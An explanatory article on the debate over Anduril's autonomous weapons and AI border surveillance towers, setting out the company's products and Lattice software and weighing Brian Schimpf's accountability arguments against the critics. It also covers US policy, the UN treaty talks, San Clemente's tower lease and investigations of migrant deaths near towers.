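# Criticism of Anduril's autonomous weapons and border surveillance, and Brian Schimpf's responses

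## What does Anduril build, and what is Brian Schimpf's role?

Anduril Industries is an American defence technology company that makes drones, missiles, uncrewed submarines and surveillance towers, along with Lattice, the software that connects them. It sells to the US armed forces, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and allied governments, including Britain and Australia. Brian Schimpf, an engineer and one of the five people who founded the company in 2017, is its chief executive. Critics have objected to Anduril's autonomous weapons, its border towers and the wider move of technology companies into arms-making. Schimpf has answered some of this criticism, and his co-founders have answered much of the rest.

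### The founders and who does what

The best-known founder is Palmer Luckey, who created the Oculus Rift virtual-reality headset and sold his start-up to Facebook for $2 billion in 2014. Luckey left Facebook in 2017 and says the company fired him for supporting Donald Trump, which Facebook denies. Trae Stephens worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government customers, before becoming a partner at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, where he looked for a defence start-up to back. Matt Grimm also came from Palantir, and Joe Chen from Oculus.

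Schimpf spent about ten years at Palantir, much of it on government programmes, and became a director of engineering. He gives the fullest account of why he left in *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril* (George and Schimpf, 2025), an interview for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. David George is a partner at the firm, which has invested in Anduril, and the questions are friendly. Schimpf recalled that the defence field had old technology, slow work and few competitors, and that people in uniform badly wanted someone to fix it. He, Stephens and Grimm were friends and had been talking about a new kind of defence company when Luckey turned up wanting to build the same thing.

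Anduril was a new kind of company mainly because of how it gets paid. Schimpf says the usual Pentagon contract covers the contractor's costs and adds a profit, so a weapon that arrives late and over budget earns its maker more. Anduril spends its investors' money on development first and then offers the government a finished product. *Anduril's AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever* (Rumage, 2026) reports that Luckey calls it a "defense product company" for that reason. Schimpf described the approach to George as investing in "things that we believe need to exist". Under this approach, Anduril often decides that a particular weapon should exist before any officer or official has asked for it.

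Schimpf runs the business, and his recent television interviews have mostly been about contracts, production and money. Luckey is the company's usual public voice and also supplies product ideas. Schimpf credits him with the border tower. Stephens is executive chairman and has kept his post at Founders Fund, which provided Anduril's first funding. Christian Brose, the company's president, also speaks for it, for instance on the need for cheaper weapons in larger numbers, which is the theme of *US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper* (Stassis, 2026). Remarks by the other three do not necessarily reflect Schimpf's views, and many of the most quoted lines about Anduril's weapons are Luckey's.

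In October 2026, soon after Luckey joined Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of automated and AI-powered weaponry, McQue and Bowman (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* that Anduril could profit from the study's recommendations. When Schimpf was asked on CNBC that month about Luckey's ties to the Trump administration, he defended the company's record on contracts, saying "We win based on the merits", according to Dina (2026) in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*.

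### From a border tower to a combat aircraft

Anduril's first product was Sentry, a solar-powered tower about ten metres tall with radar, cameras and thermal imaging. CBP was the first customer. In 2017 computer vision, the branch of AI that recognises objects in images, was only starting to work well. Schimpf told George that his team had to put desktop graphics processors into the towers and cool them with liquid so they would survive the desert heat. He said a prototype took about three months, a pilot about six, and full-scale use about two and a half years. The public dates roughly fit his account, since CBP had four towers near San Diego in early 2018 and signed a five-year contract in July 2020. Sentry towers now also monitor airports and military bases.

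Lattice, the software behind the towers, became the core of everything Anduril has sold since. The company turned next to counter-drone systems, and in 2019 it announced Anvil, a small four-rotor drone that finds another drone by computer vision and rams it on an operator's command. A version with an explosive charge followed in 2023, as did Roadrunner, a jet-powered interceptor that takes off vertically and, if it has not exploded, lands for reuse. Anduril's partnership with OpenAI also focuses on counter-drone defence.

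Anvil destroys uncrewed machines. In 2022 Anduril expanded to ground targets with its first loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target. It was an armed version of Altius, a tube-launched drone that Anduril acquired in 2021 when it bought the maker, Area-I. It can fly for about four hours and cover about 450 kilometres. Bolt-M, a later munition that fits in a backpack, can carry warheads designed for use against either vehicles or people.

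Fury, the most ambitious of the aircraft, is an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters under the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. Anduril bought the company behind the original design in 2023. It reworked the design heavily and first flew the jet on 31 October 2025. In June 2026 the Air Force gave Anduril a major contract for Fury (Costelloe, 2026, *Anduril, Mach Win Key Military Drone Contracts*). Within weeks the company had shown an autonomous tiltrotor meant to accompany Army helicopters (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril pitches a robot wingman for US Army helicopters*). By October it had unveiled a family of interceptor missiles called Steelfin.

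### Size and contracts in late 2026

Anduril has about 7,000 employees. Its 2025 revenue was $2.2 billion, and Dina puts its valuation at about $90 billion in October 2026, up from $61 billion in May. Rumage cites a forecast of about $4.3 billion in revenue and about $1 billion in losses for 2026, and Anduril does not expect to be profitable before 2030.

Most of the contract figures in the news are maximums. The largest is for an Army agreement that combines 120 separate purchasing arrangements and could reach $20 billion over ten years. If the Army spent all of it, it would spend an average of $2 billion a year, slightly less than Anduril's total revenue in 2025. On 30 September 2026, the Army signed another contract, worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, for its new battlefield command system. Ceder (2026), in *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command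 system*, reports that $162.8 million has been awarded so far, about 9% of the maximum.

The Navy deal of October 2026, worth up to $2.9 billion, has little to do with autonomous weapons. Anduril will invest $3.7 billion of its own money in a shipyard near Baltimore, and Brose told reporters that the yard would mainly make parts for the Navy's crewed Virginia-class submarines, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anduril to build $3.7bn Baltimore shipyard for Navy submarine parts*. Trump said the government would also hold a stake of roughly 40% in the yard, as Williams (2026) reported in *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play*.

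Anduril is also building a $1 billion weapons factory in Ohio and a campus in Long Beach, California. A state committee was due to vote on 2 December on a $50 million tax credit for the company. *Newsom's Final Act* (Groz, 2026) describes Anduril as a maker of AI-powered weaponry and border surveillance towers. The two product lines share most of their software.

### How Lattice works

A modern army or border force can buy more sensors than it has people to watch them. The Lattice software reduces the sensor data to the few things a person needs to see or a machine should act on. In the conversation between George and Schimpf, Schimpf gives the example of a perfect system that reports the position of every ship, aircraft and soldier in the world, which nobody could use because nobody could take it all in.

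A sensor first detects an object. Software then combines what different sensors report about it, since radar is better at measuring distance and speed, and cameras are better at telling a cow from a person. This produces a single track, which gives the object's position, direction and label. Lattice then alerts an operator, gives a machine a task, or does both.

| Step | Tower on the border | Defence of a base against drones |
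|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar picks up movement, and a camera turns towards it | Radar picks up a small flying object, and a camera turns towards it |
| Classify | Software labels it a person, an animal or a vehicle | Software labels it a bird, a friendly drone or a threat |
| Alert | A Border Patrol agent sees the image and the location | An operator sees the track and the options for stopping it |
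| Act | The agent decides whether to send someone | An interceptor launches, with or without a person's approval |

The first three rows are nearly the same by design, because a new device, armed or unarmed, connects to the same foundation. Anduril used Lattice to build the prototype of the Army's new command system. In a statement Ceder quotes, the company said a common data layer means the Army doesn't have to rebuild the architecture "for every sensor, application, or weapon".

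The two chains differ in the last row. Schimpf describes the military's main work as finding the adversary, acting against them, and checking whether the action worked. A border tower does only the finding, and an agent who reaches the spot can still discover that the software was wrong, whereas a weapon's attack can't be undone. A wrong label at the border can still send an agent to the wrong place or result in nobody being sent, but a person takes any action that follows.

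Tasking a machine means giving it a goal and letting it work out the steps. Schimpf told George that someone with a joystick still flies a Predator drone. He wants an operator to be able to tell a team of drones to search an area for ships and report back. The drones would choose their own routes, run their own target recognition and cover the gaps if some were lost. This would let one person direct many aircraft and rely less on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

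In an early military trial at a New Mexico missile range in September 2020, Lattice tracked simulated Russian cruise missiles using data from Air Force systems and detection towers. The software offered ways to respond only after a user had looked at a track and tagged it as hostile.

### Grades of autonomy

Suppose a drone is flying towards a fuel depot on an army base. Schimpf said that without much automation, stopping it often takes three people: one on the radar, one on the camera and one who fires. They may have only minutes, and they are frightened.

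Software can do the detecting and classifying, so that a single officer sees one threat and one recommended response. With a human in the loop, the officer must approve each attack before an interceptor launches, whereas with a human on the loop, the interceptor launches unless the officer stops it. The radar, software and interceptor can be identical in both cases, but the result is different if the officer does nothing. That difference matters more when twenty drones arrive at once and there is no time to look at each. A system can also have even less human oversight, either because nobody is watching or because the operator has lost the link to it.

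An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. This definition includes the on-the-loop arrangement, because the officer may intervene but does not have to, and excludes the in-the-loop arrangement, however sophisticated the software that prepared the choice.

Anduril's catalogue uses the word "autonomous" much more loosely than this. A Sentry tower detects and tracks people autonomously and carries no weapon. Bolt-M can fly its attack without further help, but the operator can first pick the target and the angle of approach, in which case a person has selected the target. Schimpf described to George an automated assault on an airfield in which drones would find threats and then "pop up to the human to ask to engage or not", which is a human in the loop. Rumage writes that Lattice in some cases acts autonomously under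 human supervision, which sounds closer to a human on the loop. It is therefore hard to tell who chooses the target from a product's name or from the fact that it flies itself.

### The critics

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of more than 300 organisations that began its work in 2013, seeks a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The main opponents of the border surveillance towers are the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group that maps them, and migrants' rights groups such as Mijente. Employees of Google and Microsoft campaigned in 2018 and 2019 against military projects that Anduril later joined or took over.

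## Do Anduril's weapons leave the decision to kill with a human?

Some of Anduril's weapons do, according to Schimpf, but for others it depends on how the customer sets them up. Stop Killer Robots and its allies think relying on the customer's setup is a poor safeguard. They want meaningful human control, in which a person understands the weapon, the target and the setting well enough to decide on each use of force and answer for it. Schimpf asks only that a human commander be accountable for what a weapon does, which leaves open how much the commander has to know or approve beforehand.

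### The campaigners' case

The Stop Killer Robots campaign wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that a person cannot meaningfully control. It would regulate the rest, for instance by limiting where, for how long and against what a weapon may operate. In 2025 the campaign argued that states already agreed on enough of this to start negotiating. The treaty would still allow some of what Anduril makes. An interceptor that only attacks drones near a base, with an operator watching, would probably be legal but regulated.

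In August 2019 the Dutch peace group PAX published *Don't Be Evil?*, a survey of 50 technology companies in 12 countries. PAX used public information and the companies' own answers to assess whether each company's technology could be relevant to autonomous weapons, whether the company worked on relevant military projects, and whether it had promised not to contribute to such weapons. PAX rated seven companies as best practice, 22 as medium concern and 21, including Anduril, Amazon and Microsoft, as high concern.

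PAX rated companies on their potential to build autonomous weapons and on whether they had promised not to, so a company could get the worst rating without having built one. In 2019 Anduril was selling border towers and had just announced a drone that rams other drones. The rating was therefore weak evidence about Anduril's products at the time. It looks better as a forecast, since the company now sells munitions for attacking vehicles and people.

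Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York who has long campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, has raised the more practical problem that outsiders do not know how often these systems misidentify objects. Even a low error rate can produce many false reports. Suppose a drone's software spots every military vehicle but also mislabels one civilian vehicle in a hundred as military. Over a road with 1,000 civilian vehicles and ten military ones, it would report about twenty military vehicles, and half of them would be civilian. An officer who knew only that the software was "99% accurate" would trust those reports far too much.

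Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) objects that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, partly because they cannot read the subtle cues that reveal a person's intentions. It also argues that biases in their algorithms could lead to more harm to people of colour, women and people with disabilities, and that it would be difficult to hold either the operator or the developer accountable because the systems are opaque and unpredictable.

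The strength of these objections depends on the weapon. Unpredictability matters for both munitions that target people and interceptors that target drones. Bias against a group of people matters greatly for the munitions but hardly at all for the interceptors.

### Schimpf's answers, and Luckey's

Schimpf told George and an audience in January 2025 that the commander who uses a weapon is accountable for its effects, and that this is the right system. He said nobody wants "full-blown AI deciding who lives and dies." He expects AI to take over the mechanical work of sorting data, so people have more context when they decide. He also said it would be unethical not to use the technology, because it lets people act with much greater precision.

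In a written statement to a Senate forum on AI and national security in December 2023, Schimpf argued that autonomous missiles and ship defences already exist, and that the law should govern how such systems are used rather than how companies develop them. He is right that such systems are not new. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which entered service around 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without waiting for a sailor to approve the shot. Anyone who wants to ban all autonomous weapons has to explain what a ship's crew should do instead, and the campaign's two-tier proposal is partly an answer to that.

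The precision argument is harder to assess because "precision" can mean hitting the point a weapon aims at or aiming only at legitimate targets. Guidance software clearly helps a weapon hit its aim point. Whether it aims only at legitimate targets depends on the error rates Asaro asks about, and Schimpf gave no figures. He also expects AI to let people operate "at a much larger scale", which could cancel the gain. If software halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target and commanders ordered four times as many strikes, the number of wrong strikes would double.

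Luckey's best-known argument compares autonomous weapons with land mines. At Pepperdine University in October 2024, he asked what moral high ground there was in a mine that can't distinguish a school bus full of children from a Russian tank. A weapon that could tell them apart would be better. However, the campaigners are not defending mines, and more than 150 countries have joined a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Luckey's comparison favours a smart weapon over a dumb one, but it doesn't address whether a smart weapon should need a person's approval before it attacks.

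In the same talk, Luckey mocked the claim that a robot should never decide who lives and dies, calling it a soundbite that America's adversaries use. Three months later, Schimpf treated almost the same principle as common ground. A company spokeswoman, Shannon Prior, told the news site TechCrunch that Luckey had not meant that robots should be programmed to kill people on their own, and that his worry was "bad people using bad AI".

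Prior's more important clarification concerned Stephens's remark about having an accountable party "in the loop for all decisions that could involve lethality". She said Stephens did not mean that a human should always make the decision, only that someone should be accountable for it. That closely matches Schimpf's wording. On a careful reading, then, the company is making a promise about who takes responsibility, which is compatible with a weapon that attacks without anyone's approval.

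### The airfield

Schimpf's own examples are a fair test of this position. In the first, the automated assault on an airfield, a person approves each attack.

Whether the officer can catch the software's mistakes depends on what the screen shows and how much time the officer has. A clear image, nearby buildings and recent movements make it possible to spot an error, but an officer who sees a blurred shape labeled "missile launcher" is mostly approving the software's classification. If the drones reported sixty possible threats in ten minutes, one officer would have ten seconds for each, and would probably stop looking very hard after the first thirty correct labels.

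Schimpf presents the speed as a benefit. He praised Palantir's work in Ukraine, where software cut the time it took to go from a satellite image to "this looks like a tank" to a person approving the target. Faster approval can save lives when the target really is a launcher about to fire. But the campaigners' standard requires that the person understand what they are approving, and a faster process may leave them too little time to notice a family sheltering beside the tank.

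Schimpf wants autonomy partly because an enemy can jam the radio link, but a drone that needs human permission to fire depends on that link when jamming is most likely. If the link fails, the drone can either hold fire, which makes jamming an effective defence, or attack without a human in the loop. Choosing the target before launch, which Anduril's Bolt-M allows, avoids some of this. That works well against a parked aircraft, but less well against the threats Schimpf was talking about, which "pop up" during the attack.

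Schimpf also expects the arrangement to change. He called the present stage the "crawl phase", in which engineers automate basic tasks and keep the results predictable. Beyond that, he said, the limits become "a matter of policy and degree and scope" to work out with the military. He added, "I don't want to design anything that precludes more advanced forms of this". This makes sense for a company that expects its customers' needs to change, but it also means that a customer could later remove the request for approval at the airfield.

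### Drones with minutes to spare

The second example is defending a base against drones. Schimpf wants software to suggest responses, "and then have the system just automatically carry it out from there". He said that in this setting "there's no choice, because the timelines are too short".

His wording could describe an officer in the loop, who chooses one of the suggested responses, or an officer on the loop, who switches on an automatic mode when the attack begins. The officer on the loop approves a rule, such as "destroy any drone that enters this area in the next hour", but not individual shots. In a massed attack, that may be the only approval a person can realistically give.

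The campaigners' case is weakest here. The targets are machines, the area is small, and hesitation could kill the people the system protects. But people are still at risk, because the software can mistake something else for a drone or missile. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They formally made the decision, but this didn't prevent the mistake because the only information they had time to use was the computer's wrong classification.

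Schimpf also wants counter-drone defence to spread from operations centres to "every vehicle in the field". The war in Ukraine has shown that this is needed. But supervision, now done by a small team of specialists, would then often fall to an ordinary soldier with other work to do. That soldier would have less training and be able to see less, which would make accountability a heavier burden.

### Who answers for a mistake?

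Naming the commander as the person responsible doesn't ensure that anyone will be held to account. Human Rights Watch explained the legal difficulty in *Mind the Gap* (2015). War crimes generally require intent or recklessness. A commander who knew or should have known about subordinates' crimes and failed to act can also be guilty. But a machine can't commit a crime, so a commander who uses an approved weapon in good faith and then learns that it has destroyed a bus has probably committed no crime.

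Lawsuits are a weak alternative. US law largely protects the government from claims over combat, and courts have extended much of that protection to contractors. One defence for contractors applies when the government approved reasonably precise specifications for the product. Anduril designs many of its weapons before the government asks for them, which might weaken that defence.

Schimpf could fairly reply that ordinary weapons have the same gap, since human control doesn't guarantee a correct decision or a trial. In October 2015 an American gunship with a human crew attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military concluded that the attack was a mistake, disciplined 16 people and charged nobody with a crime.

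Still, investigators at Kunduz could ask the crew and their commanders what they had believed and why. With an autonomous weapon, part of the answer is in software that a contractor trained and the commander never examined. The International Committee of the Red Cross writes in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of such weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck". That makes it difficult to blame a commander for failing to foresee whom the weapon would hit.

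The accountability argument therefore works when the commander knows the weapon's error rates, limits its area and running time, and can stop it. It works reasonably well for base defence and badly for a munition searching a town. The commander has to get much of that knowledge from the manufacturer, but Schimpf's formula leaves out the manufacturer's own responsibility. The Pentagon has taken a similar position. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted an official who said that a human is always in the loop, and that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command rather than with software.

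### The American rule

US policy does not require a human in the loop. The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the revision, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

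The directive does require weapons to go through realistic testing, and some need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Schimpf's largest customer has therefore regulated development since 2012, which is in tension with his principle that rules should cover the use of weapons but not their development.

But the senior review has large exemptions. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, generally do not need it. Nor do autonomous defences that protect a staffed base or vehicle from a fast or massed attack, provided that an operator supervises them and they target only equipment. Both of Schimpf's examples would therefore usually be exempt. This may help explain why, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), no weapon had been required to undergo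 the review as of March 2019, more than six years after the directive's first version.

Tan (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons count as semi-autonomous only because policy requires an operator to select the target, even though the machine could do it alone. An order could make such a weapon autonomous without any new engineering, which is the practical weakness of regulating use alone. Regulating development is also difficult, because the same detection software runs in an unarmed border tower, and a law against developing it would cover far more than weapons.

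The human-judgment requirement has been under pressure throughout 2026. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that on 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Human Rights Watch wrote that a January memo had "apparently removed" the requirement. That seems too strong, because in June Senator Ruben Gallego still described the directive as the Pentagon's core policy. But the Pentagon did punish the AI company Anthropic for refusing to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons. Schimpf's main customer was unwilling to sign a contract that ruled out machines deciding who lives and dies, though he may be right that nobody wants them to.

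On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year afterwards. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had no fixed revision cycle before. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He listed the 2023 text's requirements that weapons function as intended, stay within a defined area, allow someone to terminate an attack and resist enemy manipulation. A commander would need conditions close to these to be meaningfully accountable.

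Some senators want to put the principle into law. In June, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Other provisions would make the Pentagon tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons, and those reports could eventually answer part of Asaro's question. According to NOTUS, the bill's main gap is that it does not explain what human judgment would look like.

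### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. A group of experts finished three years of work on 5 September 2026 with a report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down", although a record number of states supported negotiating binding rules. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

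The campaign had placed its hopes in the convention's review conference in November. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), it told states that they "must mandate negotiations" there, and halfway through the conference it counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. But Ziegler wrote in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. They agreed to keep talking, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the US and Russia. It is still undecided whether any future measures would be binding.

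Supportive states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States could stay out, and Anduril's American contracts would continue much as before. Its customers among US allies differ on human control. Britain's defence ministry has endorsed "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Australia did not join the 42 states that backed the same standard in September 2025.

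## What do Anduril's border towers do to the people they watch?

A Sentry tower detects people and sends their location to the Border Patrol. Critics complain that the towers watch residents who have done nothing wrong, and that people die of heat and thirst near towers that should have led agents to them. Good evidence supports both complaints. It is much harder to tell how far Anduril's equipment is to blame for the deaths, because CBP doesn't publish the records that could show this.

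### Tower numbers and contracts

Robertson reported in The Verge that Anduril's July 2020 contract was for 200 towers (*Palmer Luckey’s surveillance startup Anduril signs contract for ‘virtual border wall’*). The company announced its 300th tower in September 2024. The best source on the whole network is the *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), in which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviews the largest purchases of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department.

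The GAO gives the current number of towers as 803 on one page and 830 on the next. EFF and others have repeated the higher figure, but 803 is almost certainly right. Officials told the auditors that 1,497 new towers would bring the total to about 2,300 by March 2034, and adding 1,497 to 803 gives exactly 2,300. By that count, Anduril has built more than a third of the network.

Reports also disagree about how much money the towers will get. The San Diego Union-Tribune (2026) wrote that the 2025 tax and spending law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, directed $6 billion to AI towers, but that seems to be the law's total for border technology. CBP officials told the GAO that they expect about $1 billion of it to go to towers. That is still roughly ten times the $102 million that FedScoop reported for towers in the 2025 budget.

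Even $1 billion may not be enough. In August 2024 DHS let CBP spend $34 million on up to 42 more autonomous towers, or about $810,000 each. At that price, 1,497 towers would cost $1.2 billion, and the $1 billion also has to pay for adding AI to older towers.

The law funds only towers that CBP has tested and accepted as autonomous. Anduril's were the first to qualify, and the Union-Tribune says the company got most of the money at first. Its position is now less secure, because the GAO expects General Dynamics, Elbit America and Advanced Technology Systems Company to compete for future orders of autonomous systems. Those three hold contracts from 2023 worth up to $1.8 billion, although Defense Daily's *CBP Plans To Spend $1.8 Billion On New Border Surveillance Towers* put their first orders at only $67.8 million combined.

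DHS has supervised the tower programme loosely. The programme has had no approved baseline for cost and schedule since DHS set it up in 2022. In October 2025 the department decided to dissolve the office that oversaw its major purchases, though officials said they had restored at least part of it by May 2026.

CBP plans to put the new towers on coasts and waterways. It has planned a test of an Anduril tower on the Great Lakes, according to 404 Media's *CBP Is Testing Palmer Luckey's AI-Powered Surveillance Towers in the Great Lakes*. La Jornada San Luis' *Patrulla Fronteriza de EU instala torre de vigilancia con radar y cámaras* (2026) reports that the Border Patrol installed the first of eight maritime towers near San Diego in November. This expansion makes the privacy question more pressing because far more people live along the California coast than in the Arizona desert.

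### San Clemente

San Clemente is a California city of 62,000 people, about 75 miles from the Mexican border. CBP wanted to put an Anduril tower on a ridge there to look for pangas, the small open boats that smugglers use. Oakland Privacy, a citizens' coalition against surveillance, believes the tower would be Anduril's first in a densely populated area away from the border, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026).

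The site is 1.5 miles inland, so much of San Clemente lies between the tower and the sea. In April 2026 EFF wrote that CBP's photographs showed what looked like the long-range maritime model, whose camera could see as far as nine miles. That range would cover the whole city and possibly part of the next town.

City officials proposed a lease that would prohibit CBP from watching neighbourhoods. CBP refused, saying a ban would be "contrary to the spirit and intent of the deployment". It said it would configure the tower to avoid scanning homes, but that if the tower detected a smuggling boat and the passengers ran inland, the tower might keep tracking them through the streets.

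CBP has a point, since a tower that had to stop tracking people once they reached the beach would be of limited use. But a narrower clause could have allowed tracking after a landing and prohibited it the rest of the time. Farzan reported in *San Clemente approves controversial Border Patrol agreement to deploy coastal surveillance cameras* that CBP would make no contractual promise about residential areas.

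The city can't check how CBP uses the tower either. CBP said the screen its agents use is proprietary and viewing it requires special clearance. It might occasionally share screenshots to show that nobody is watching homes, but screenshots selected by CBP would prove very little.

Councilman Zhen Wu asked for written privacy protections in November 2025, according to Voice of OC's *San Clemente Eyes Installing Border Patrol Cameras to Look for Panga Boats* (2025). Wu also worried about a conflict with SB 54, the state law that limits local help with immigration enforcement. The city attorney could not guarantee there was no conflict.

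On 20 January 2026 the council approved the lease by three votes to one, with Wu abstaining. Voice of OC (2026) reported that more than 20 residents spoke and nearly all opposed it. Mayor Rick Loeffler, who spent 37 years in law enforcement, thought safety outweighed privacy. Councilman Victor Cabral said the mobile phone companies that rent city land collect more data on residents, which may be true, but those companies can't send Border Patrol agents to residents' homes.

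Mark Enmeier, who cast the vote against the lease, pointed out that it could last 20 years and that nobody knows what later administrations will do with the camera. CBP will pay a one-time fee of $10 for the site. The city acknowledged that boat landings there had not increased.

ABC7's *San Clemente approves high-powered Border Patrol camera to monitor panga boats* (2026) reported that CBP could start installation within days and was considering a second camera at the pier. In April, EFF still called the tower "proposed" and urged residents to oppose it. It is unclear whether the tower is now running.

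### What happens to the images

CBP might keep images for only 30 days, according to a CBP privacy document that EFF quotes, but the document also says that the agency will keep data for training the software and that "these records should not be deleted". A picture of a woman walking her dog could therefore be deleted from the agents' system after a month but stay in the training data indefinitely. EFF objects that taxpayers would be paying to have their own data improve Anduril's product.

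In 2020 CBP said it would work with the National Archives on a timetable for deleting training data. When EFF asked for records of those discussions, the Archives said it had none. The artist D.A. Gonzales has tried to find out what the cameras recorded of him by photographing border cameras and then filing freedom-of-information requests. Rosenthal (2026), in *What AI surveillance sees in the Borderlands*, describes the project as documenting the limits of transparency.

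A 2024 GAO review found that CBP's policies for its towers addressed none of six standard privacy protections. These cover what data an agency collects and why, whom it shares them with, how it secures them, how long it keeps them and who is accountable.

The government holds that towers which only detect people do not affect their rights, but detection can lead to identification. The software labels a distant figure "human" without attaching a name, which is less intrusive than a licence-plate reader that can lead straight to a car's owner. The tower also stores the image, however, and its alert gives an agent the person's location, so the agent can go there and ask who they are. If the person has no legal status, they may be deported.

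Residents have little say in whether a tower detects them. EFF found an Anduril tower outside a caravan park in Mission, Texas. The tower could not monitor the border without also recording the community, and two churches were within its view. An advocate told AZPM, a public broadcaster in Arizona, that towers in such places detect people leaving for work or going to the mailbox.

Better privacy rules would not satisfy every critic. In *The Deadly Digital Border Wall* (2021), the immigrant-rights groups Mijente and Just Futures Law, together with the No Border Wall Coalition, object to the towers as part of a system for detaining and deporting people. Shorter data retention periods would leave that system intact. The British group Migrants' Rights Network makes a similar case against Anduril's towers on the English coast in *The UK's AI Borders*, which argues that talk of saving lives serves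 as a humanitarian "guise".

### More than 1,050 deaths within range

José Morales Bernal crossed into New Mexico on 8 April 2024, the day before his 32nd birthday. He was within range of three Anduril towers, but workers at a landfill noticed him before the Border Patrol did. He died of exposure, and his body lay 360 feet from the nearest tower.

His case opens a 15-month investigation by MIT Technology Review with Times of San Diego. O'Donnell and Guo (2026), in *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance*, compared nearly 4,000 places where human remains had been found since 2015 with the locations of nearly 600 towers. They found that more than 1,050 people had died within a tower's advertised range. Nearly two-thirds of the towers had at least one such death, and more than 110 of the people died within range of towers Anduril had built since 2021.

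The journalists had to assemble much of the data themselves. Texas has no statewide online record of migrant deaths, so they asked sheriffs in 17 counties for records and got usable files from 14. For other states, they drew partly on lists kept by volunteer groups. One of these groups, No More Deaths, warns that its *US-Mexico Border Death Database* can't count people whose bodies haven't been found.

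CBP publishes no full map of its towers either, and the investigation relied on EFF's map. By January 2026 EFF had mapped 585 towers, over 200 fewer than the GAO counted, although some of the unmapped towers are on the Canadian border. So the true number of deaths within range is probably higher than 1,050.

But "within range" is a loose measure. EFF says one General Dynamics model has a range of up to 7.5 miles, which means a circle of about 177 square miles. In mountains, terrain can hide much of that area from the camera.

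Graciela Gómez Hernández, a 30-year-old Mexican woman, died after crossing the border near Tijuana in September 2025. On the afternoon she crossed, she sent her family a voice message saying she could not go on. *She died at the San Diego border* (Perlmutter, 2026) reported that a General Dynamics tower stood one mile from where she died. An Anduril tower was 1.4 miles away, on the other side of a hill. She was within range of both towers, but the hill probably blocked the Anduril tower's view of her.

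Perlmutter counted at least 138 cases in four years in which human remains lay within range of a tower in California. MIT Technology Review used a terrain model to check whether hills blocked the view, and estimated that a camera would have had a clear view of more than half of the sites. Blind spots therefore explain many of the cases, but not the about 70 or more at sites with a clear view.

Tower installation dates are another source of error. CBP doesn't publish them, so the journalists estimated them, partly from satellite images. If one image shows bare ground in March and the next shows a tower in September, a death in June could have happened before or after the tower was installed. This matters most for Anduril, whose towers are the newest and can be moved.

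### What the count can't show

A death in clear view of a working tower could still have happened in several ways. The software might have missed the person, labelled them an animal, or sent an alert that no agent had time to answer. The person might also have walked past the tower unnoticed and later collapsed under a bush, where no camera could have seen them.

Current and former agents and officials told O'Donnell and Guo that some of these failures do happen. They described algorithms that classified groups of people as cattle, towers that failed to record crossings, and too few agents to respond to alerts. A leaked Border Patrol memo from October 2024 said that about 150 of the 500 cameras on an older system, which Anduril didn't make, were not working.

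These accounts show what can go wrong, but measuring how often it did would require comparing each death with the tower's log for the person's last days. According to the investigation, CBP has had the means to do this since at least 2015. The journalists' sources said it has never carried out such an audit.

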